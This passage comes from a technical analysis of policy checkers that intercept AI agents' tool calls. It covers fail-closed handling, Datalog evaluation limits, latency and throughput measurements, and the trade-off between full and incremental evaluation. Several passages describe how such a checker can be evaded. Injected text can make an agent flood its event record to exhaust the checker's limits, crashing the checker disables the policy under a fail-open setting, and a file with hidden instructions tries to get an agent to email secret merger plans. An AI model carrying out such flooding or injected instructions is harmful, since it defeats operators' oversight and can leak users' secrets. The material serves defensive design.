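Sometimes no verdict arrives because the checker has crashed, lost its connection or fallen too far behind. A rule that refuses by default doesn't help then, because the rules aren't being evaluated. The wrapper itself has to block the action when it gets no verdict. In the plugin from SASY Labs, the part that intercepts calls blocks them if it can't reach the checker. An operator can reverse this with the SASY_FAIL_OPEN setting, but then an attacker who crashes the checker also disables the policy.

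The wrapper also needs to handle late verdicts. Suppose it stops waiting after two seconds and reports a refusal, and the agent requests the same refund again. If a verdict permitting the first request then arrives and the wrapper acts on it, both refunds may go out. Each request should have its own identifier so that the wrapper can discard a verdict on a request it has already closed.

The Haskell version of Biscuit's evaluator limits each evaluation to 1,000 facts, 100 iterations and 1,000 microseconds by default, according to Hackage's *Auth.Biscuit.Datalog.Executor* (2021). An evaluation that exceeds one of these limits ends with the error TooManyFacts, TooManyIterations or Timeout, none of which counts as permission. This is essential for rules with "not", because an unfinished evaluation may have stopped before it derived the fact that would have led to a refusal.

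Evaluations that finish can also fail, because a deny rule matches, a required check fails, or no policy matches. It helps the agent to know which kind of failure occurred, since repeating the same request may make sense after a timeout, but after a deny rule matches, the agent has to do something else.

In the Rust version, the stages of a check share one time limit, according to Docs.rs. The evaluator first derives all the facts it can, then tests the policies in the time left. When it runs the policy's checks, it looks at the clock only after each query, so a single slow query can overrun the limit. The result is still an error, but it comes late, so an operator who needs an answer by a fixed time should give the wrapper its own clock.

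Biscuit's default limits suit a small set of facts about one request but are too low for an agent's event graph. On a chain where each event depends directly only on the one before, Depends exceeds the limit of 1,000 facts at the 46th event. Taint moves along one edge per iteration, so evaluation reaches the limit of 100 iterations after about 100 events. Callers can raise the limits, but they must set them high enough for the longest run they expect. An event graph never shrinks, so once a run exceeds the limit on facts, every later check that needs the same relation will fail.

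### An agent that floods the record

An agent can reach these limits on purpose. In the example, the attacker's text in v3 might tell the agent to list a harmless folder 500 times before it sends the email. The checker would allow every listing, and each would add two events to the record, a call and a result. A run that already had 380 events would grow to 1,380. The table shows how the number of recursive firings in one check would change if every event depended on all earlier ones.

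| Relation and method | 380 events | 1,380 events | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends, full re-evaluation | 9.1 million | 437 million | 48 times |
| Depends, incremental | 71,631 | 950,131 | 13 times |
| Tainted, full re-evaluation | 72,010 | 951,510 | 13 times |
| Tainted, incremental | 379 | 1,379 | 3.6 times |

If the wrapper releases actions after a timeout, this attack leaks the secret. If it refuses them, the attack only stops the agent from working, though it can still harm others who share the checker. A FORGE worker must process updates in order, so one agent's request may wait behind thousands of events from another agent in the same graph. The description of the system's first version explicitly excludes denial of service from the attacks the system defends against.

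FORGE leaves a refused action out of the graph, but the record can still grow. The agent receives an explanation and writes another message, and messages enter the graph without a check. An agent that keeps repeating a forbidden request can therefore make the record longer without running a tool.

An operator can limit the number of events per run and require a person's approval to continue past that number. A counter in the wrapper can enforce this without evaluating any rules, so it keeps working when the checker is slow. Giving each run its own worker and time limit would prevent one agent from delaying the rest. Neither measure can distinguish an attack from a long but legitimate task, so the operator has to set the limit well above the length of normal runs.

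## Measured latency and the choice between full and incremental evaluation

A wrapper's time limit has to be longer than a normal check takes. The first five parts of the delay in the table make up the authorization latency. Retries come after the verdict, but they lengthen the whole task.

| Part of the delay | What happens | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | the wrapper stops the call and collects its arguments and the agent's credential | large arguments, a busy agent process |
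| Transport | the request travels to the checker and the verdict travels back | a checker on another machine |
| Synchronisation | the request waits for a worker whose copy of the event graph is recent enough | bursts of events from other agents |
| Rule evaluation | the worker applies the policy | a long record, an inefficient rule |
| Outside functions | a rule calls other software, such as a language model that judges a text | a slow service, repeated calls |
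| Retries | the agent reads the refusal and tries something else | strict or faulty rules |

The choice between full and incremental evaluation mainly affects the time spent evaluating rules. If the checker is a separate process, communicating with it also takes time, even on a single machine. For example, the sasy client on PyPI sends requests to a separate engine, and the local setup uses Docker containers.

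Authorization latency doesn't include the time it takes to record the run. In the 1,000-event model, the last event alone adds 999 edges, which FORGE has to register before it passes the event on.

### FORGE's latency and throughput

Palumbo and colleagues measured FORGE's latency on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's written policy. They chose eight airline tasks to cover bookings, changes, cancellations, and longer runs with lookups and refusals. GPT-5.2 was the agent, and Claude Opus 4.5 played the customer. Between one and 32 agents worked at once, with three to 16 runs of each task.

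With 32 agents, the median latency was 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor, the part of FORGE that computes the verdict. At the client it was 0.72 milliseconds, which also includes the wrapper, transport and response processing. The difference between the medians is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that about three quarters of the delay arose outside the monitor. Even a rule engine that took no time would therefore leave a delay of about half a millisecond.

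A median also doesn't show how slow the slowest checks are. If one check in a hundred took two seconds, the median would hardly change, but a run with 100 tool calls would contain one such wait on average. An operator who sets a time limit also needs the 99th percentile or the maximum.

Palumbo and colleagues measured throughput by replaying 998 authorization calls recorded in 128 sessions, about eight per session. Each trial sent the whole set 100 times over 64 connections. The monitor made about 24,000 decisions per second, so a trial lasted about four seconds.

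This is far more than the airline agents needed. With eight checks in a task of about 70 seconds, an agent requests a verdict roughly every nine seconds, so 32 agents make three or four requests per second.

However, the replay used a fixed graph. The engine had loaded the final graph from the recorded sessions and warmed up before timing began, and no events arrived during the test. The result therefore leaves out the time to receive new events and, in an incremental engine, to update stored conclusions. It can't show which kind of evaluation is faster on a growing record. The graphs grew in the live test, but if its sessions were about as long as the recorded ones, they ended after about eight checks. Neither test shows how latency would change over a run with 191 tool calls.

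### Clocks that measure different things

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for another checker that intercepts tool calls, measured over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local deployment. The 95th percentile was 14.7 milliseconds and the 99th was 23.1, although the paper's chart of the same test shows slightly different values.

AEGIS extracts all text from a call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns for attacks such as database injection. It then checks the form and content of the arguments against rules that it compiles once and caches. Apart from a limit on requests per minute, its checks don't use the history of the run. It could detect a suspicious database command, but not that the email v6 depends on both the vendor's file and the secret.

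Although AEGIS does no reasoning over a history, its median latency is more than eleven times FORGE's client-side median. The two tests differ in hardware, transport and code, so this gap doesn't mean that Datalog rules are faster than pattern matching. Yuan and colleagues measured only the total latency, which includes an HTTP round trip, so the time spent evaluating the rules is unknown.

| Result | What the measurement includes | What it leaves out |
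|---|---|---|
| FORGE monitor, 0.19 ms median | processing at the monitor | wrapper, transport |
| FORGE client, 0.72 ms median | wrapper, transport, monitor, response | recording of other events, retries |
| FORGE replay, about 24,000 decisions per second | sending requests, reaching verdicts, writing results | graph updates, wrapper, model and tools |
| AEGIS, 8.3 ms median | extraction, HTTP round trip, pattern matching, policy rules | human review, retries |

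In Sapien's tests, too, intercepting and logging a call took far longer than checking the rules.

Human review takes far longer than any of these checks. When AEGIS sends a risky call to a person, the agent's software polls for a decision every two seconds and stops waiting after five minutes. Because of this polling, the agent waits another second on average after the person decides, about 120 times the median delay of an automatic check.

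### Rules that call a language model

In the OpenClaw deployment, a rule uses a language model to check whether a reply reveals private reasons for being busy. When a manager asks whether Alex is free for a meeting, the private agent's first draft mentions doctor's appointments, so the checker blocks it. The agent then rewrites the reply to give only the free and busy times, and the checker lets it through.

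This exchange takes at least four model calls: the draft, the first judgement, the new version and the second judgement. If each call took one second, the two judgements alone would take more than 2,700 times as long as FORGE's median client-side check.

The order of conditions in the privacy rule helps limit calls to the language model. The rule first checks whether the action delivers a reply, who requested the reply and which agent wrote it. The call to the language model comes last, so an engine that follows this order makes it only for actions that pass the earlier checks.

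Full re-evaluation can be slow when a rule checks past events. For example, a policy might use a language model to decide whether each file the agent has read contains hidden instructions. After 40 files, a checker that starts from scratch would make 40 model calls to reach a single verdict. If each call took one second and they ran one after another, that would take 40 seconds.

The checker can avoid asking a language model the same question twice by storing each answer with the text it concerns, which doesn't require an incremental Datalog engine. Storing answers also makes the verdicts more consistent, because the model may answer differently the second time. The checker shouldn't reuse answers about things that change, such as whether an order is still open.

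### Whole-task times and retries

The October 2026 version of the paper by Palumbo and colleagues also compares whole-task times with and without FORGE. Its summary of results refers to medians, but its tables and detailed results give these times as means. A few very long runs can raise a mean considerably, so these times are not directly comparable with the median latencies above.

| Test | Runs per setting | Mean without FORGE | Mean with FORGE | Increase |
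|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 600 | 67.1 s | 70.7 s | 3.6 s (5%) |
| MALADE | 15 | 59.4 s | 67.3 s | 7.9 s (13%) |
| AgentDojo | 5,230 | 5.93 s | 7.70 s | 1.77 s (30%) |

MALADE is a system of five agents that uses US drug labels to judge whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. In both AgentDojo settings, the software repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

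The checks account for very little of these increases. Eight checks at 0.72 milliseconds each take about 6 milliseconds, while the airline tasks took 3.6 seconds longer.

Retries are a much better explanation of the increase for MALADE. Its policy requires an agent to get approval before querying the drug database. The agent often tries the query first, reads the refusal, requests approval and repeats the query. FORGE refused 40 calls in the 15 runs. If retries caused the whole increase, each refusal added about three seconds.

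On AgentDojo, two Datalog policies ran under the same checker but led to different run times.

| Defence | Mean time per run | Runs with at least one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 s | none |
| Language model selects the allowed tools | 6.40 s | not reported |
| Rules that trace each action's target | 7.70 s | 1,726 of 5,230 |
| Rules that refuse after any untrusted content | 10.18 s | 3,032 of 5,230 |

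The rules that trace targets are much more complex, but runs with them were shorter because the checker refused fewer calls. A policy author who wants faster tasks is likely to gain more from avoiding unnecessary refusals than from simplifying the rules.

The number of refusals doesn't fully explain the differences in time, however. In a smaller test, an agent read a file in which an attacker had hidden instructions to email secret merger plans. Under a policy that combined taint and secrecy labels, the checker refused six calls, and the mean time was 11.1 seconds per scenario. Under a policy based on clearance levels, it refused nine calls when the agent had top-secret clearance, but the mean was only 7.9 seconds. Each policy had only five trials of the attack and five of a harmless task. The times also depend on what the agent does after a refusal, such as whether it gives up or continues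 with the rest of the task.

The airline result also depends on how often the checker refuses calls. An intermediate version of the paper reports a much larger increase, from 47.7 to 65.7 seconds, on three tasks chosen because agents tended to break the rules. In that test, the agent under FORGE didn't have the written policy in its prompt, so it learned about a rule only when the checker refused a call. The October version used all 50 airline tasks and gave the agent the written policy in both settings. Only 68 of the 600 runs under FORGE contained a refusal. An operator can probably save time by including the policy in the prompt as well as enforcing it.

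Even so, retries may not explain all of the later increase. FORGE refused 93 calls in those 600 runs, so each refusal would have had to add an average of 23 seconds to account for it. That is possible if the agent has to go back to the customer, but some of the 3.6 seconds may be chance variation between runs.

An agent may also fail to recover from a refusal. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested four small programs, called gates, that check airline bookings before an agent changes them. The gates make no model calls, but the paper doesn't report how long they take. The gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small older model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. But on one task the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. A wrapper could limit such loops by ending the run or calling a person after a fixed number of similar refusals.

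Mistaken refusals waste time too. Reddy and colleagues found that a gate for baggage rules was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. AEGIS wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, all database queries that resembled an attack. If each mistake added three seconds, as a refusal did in MALADE, mistakes would add an average of 36 milliseconds per call, more than four times the median delay of the check itself.

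### FORGE's change of engine

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Palumbo and colleagues called the system PCAS and used Differential Datalog. In the October version, they replace Differential Datalog with the evaluator derived from Soufflé and give no reason for the change. They leave incremental evaluation to future work, noting that it has its own overhead but may become faster than full re-evaluation in long sessions.

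The published task times can't show which engine is faster, because the tests changed along with the engine. All three versions of the paper report 15 runs of MALADE with the checker and 15 without.

| Version | Engine | Refused calls | Mean without checker | Mean with checker | Added time per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAS | Differential Datalog | 110 | 65.8 s | 102.5 s | 5.0 s |
| Intermediate version | Soufflé | 66 | 72.5 s | 95.4 s | 5.2 s |
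| October version | derived from Soufflé | 40 | 59.4 s | 67.3 s | 3.0 s |

The last column divides the total added time by the number of refusals. The added time per run fell from 36.7 to 7.9 seconds, but the number of refusals also fell, from 110 to 40, so the drop in time doesn't by itself show that the engine got faster. The added time per refusal stayed nearly the same when the engine changed between the first two versions. It fell only in the October version, when the engine was already based on Soufflé. A fair comparison would run both engines on the same recorded events and requests, with the same policy.

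### Calculating the break-even point

An incremental engine has to save enough rule firings to make up for its overhead. The time for one check is roughly:

```
full re-evaluation:      c × W(n)
incremental evaluation:  u + k × c × D(n)
```

W(n) is the number of firings needed to evaluate a record of n events from scratch, and D(n) is the number needed to process the delta. The constant c is the time per firing in the ordinary engine. The incremental engine takes k times as long per firing because it also maintains indexes and counts. The constant u is the extra fixed time for an update, however small. Incremental evaluation is faster when:

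```
W(n) − k × D(n)  >  u / c
```

The following values are illustrative and don't come from a test of an agent checker. Let c be 0.1 microseconds, k be 3 and u be 1 millisecond, which is within the range of about 0.15 to 7 milliseconds that small updates took in the tests of differential dataflow. Then u/c is 10,000, so an incremental update has to save more than 10,000 firings.

The table applies the formula to a short run and a long run. In both, every event depends on all earlier ones and the first event is untrusted. The table counts only recursive firings. It also assumes that the incremental engine processed all earlier events while the model was writing, so the delta contains only the candidate action.

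| Run | Relation | Firings, full | Firings, incremental | Time, full | Time, incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 events | Tainted | 1,225 | 49 | 0.12 ms | 1.01 ms |
| 50 events | Depends | 19,600 | 1,176 | 1.96 ms | 1.35 ms |
| 1,000 events | Tainted | 499,500 | 999 | 50 ms | 1.3 ms |
| 1,000 events | Depends | 166 million | 498,501 | 16.6 s | 151 ms |

For the short agent run, full re-evaluation of Tainted is about eight times faster than incremental evaluation, and the two methods are close in speed for Depends. For the long agent run, incremental evaluation is faster for both relations.

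The break-even length also depends on the shape of the event graph and on the fixed update time. The next table shows roughly how many events a run needs before incremental evaluation is faster, for dense graphs like the one above and for simple chains.

| Relation and graph | u = 0.1 ms | u = 1 ms | u = 7 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends, dense | 23 | 44 | 79 |
| Tainted, dense | 49 | 145 | 378 |
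| Depends, chain | 50 | 146 | 379 |
| Tainted, chain | 1,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 |

Real agent runs fall between the two shapes. An incremental engine may never save enough time to offset its overhead when computing a simple label on a sparse graph, but it can do so within a few dozen events when computing the Depends relation on a dense graph.

FORGE's measured latency is consistent with full re-evaluation being the better choice for short sessions. The monitor's median total latency was 0.19 milliseconds, so an incremental engine with a fixed update time of one millisecond would be slower even if it did no other work.

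### What the saving is worth over a whole run

A method can be much faster per check and still make little difference to the agent. Consider the long run again, with 500 tool calls and 500 results, and suppose the model takes five seconds to write each request. The model then spends about 42 minutes writing. With the same illustrative values, the total time the agent waits for recursive rule evaluation would be:

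| Method | Total wait |
|---|---|
| Tainted, full re-evaluation | 8 seconds |
| Tainted, incremental | 0.6 seconds |
| Depends, full re-evaluation | 35 minutes |
| Depends, incremental | 25 seconds |
| Depends, goal-directed, with the rule in its favourable direction | 8 seconds |

For Tainted, an incremental engine would save less than eight seconds in a 42-minute run, which hardly justifies the extra memory and the risk of stale conclusions. For Depends, full re-evaluation would nearly double the run's length. But the goal-directed version avoids most of that work without storing any conclusions, and in this example it is also faster than incremental evaluation. An operator with a slow policy should therefore try a simpler label or a goal-directed rule before changing the engine.

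Incremental evaluation is more attractive when many rules share a relation that takes long to compute, or when a policy needs every pair in such a relation. It also suits a checker that must return a result within a few milliseconds, even late in a long run. In the example, the last full check of Tainted takes 50 milliseconds, which would be too slow if the limit were 10.

The formula leaves out two drawbacks of incremental evaluation. One appears when several agents share a graph. The engine has to update Depends for every new event, including messages with no check immediately after them. At 1,000 events, each update takes 151 milliseconds, so a single worker can process only six or seven events per second. If the agents produce more than that, the worker falls behind, and requests wait longer for synchronisation.

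Retractions also add latency. With these values, the incremental engine takes about 150 milliseconds to withdraw all the taint labels if a reviewer clears the only untrusted event in the long agent run. Such a change may be rare, but the time limit still has to allow for it if the agent is waiting.

An operator can replace the illustrative values with measurements by replaying recorded runs through both engines. Unlike FORGE's throughput test, the replay would have to add events in their original order and make each check where it occurred. Timing the checks after 50, 200 and 1,000 events would show how quickly each method slows down as a run grows. The recordings should include refusals and retractions, and the results should include high percentiles as well as medians.
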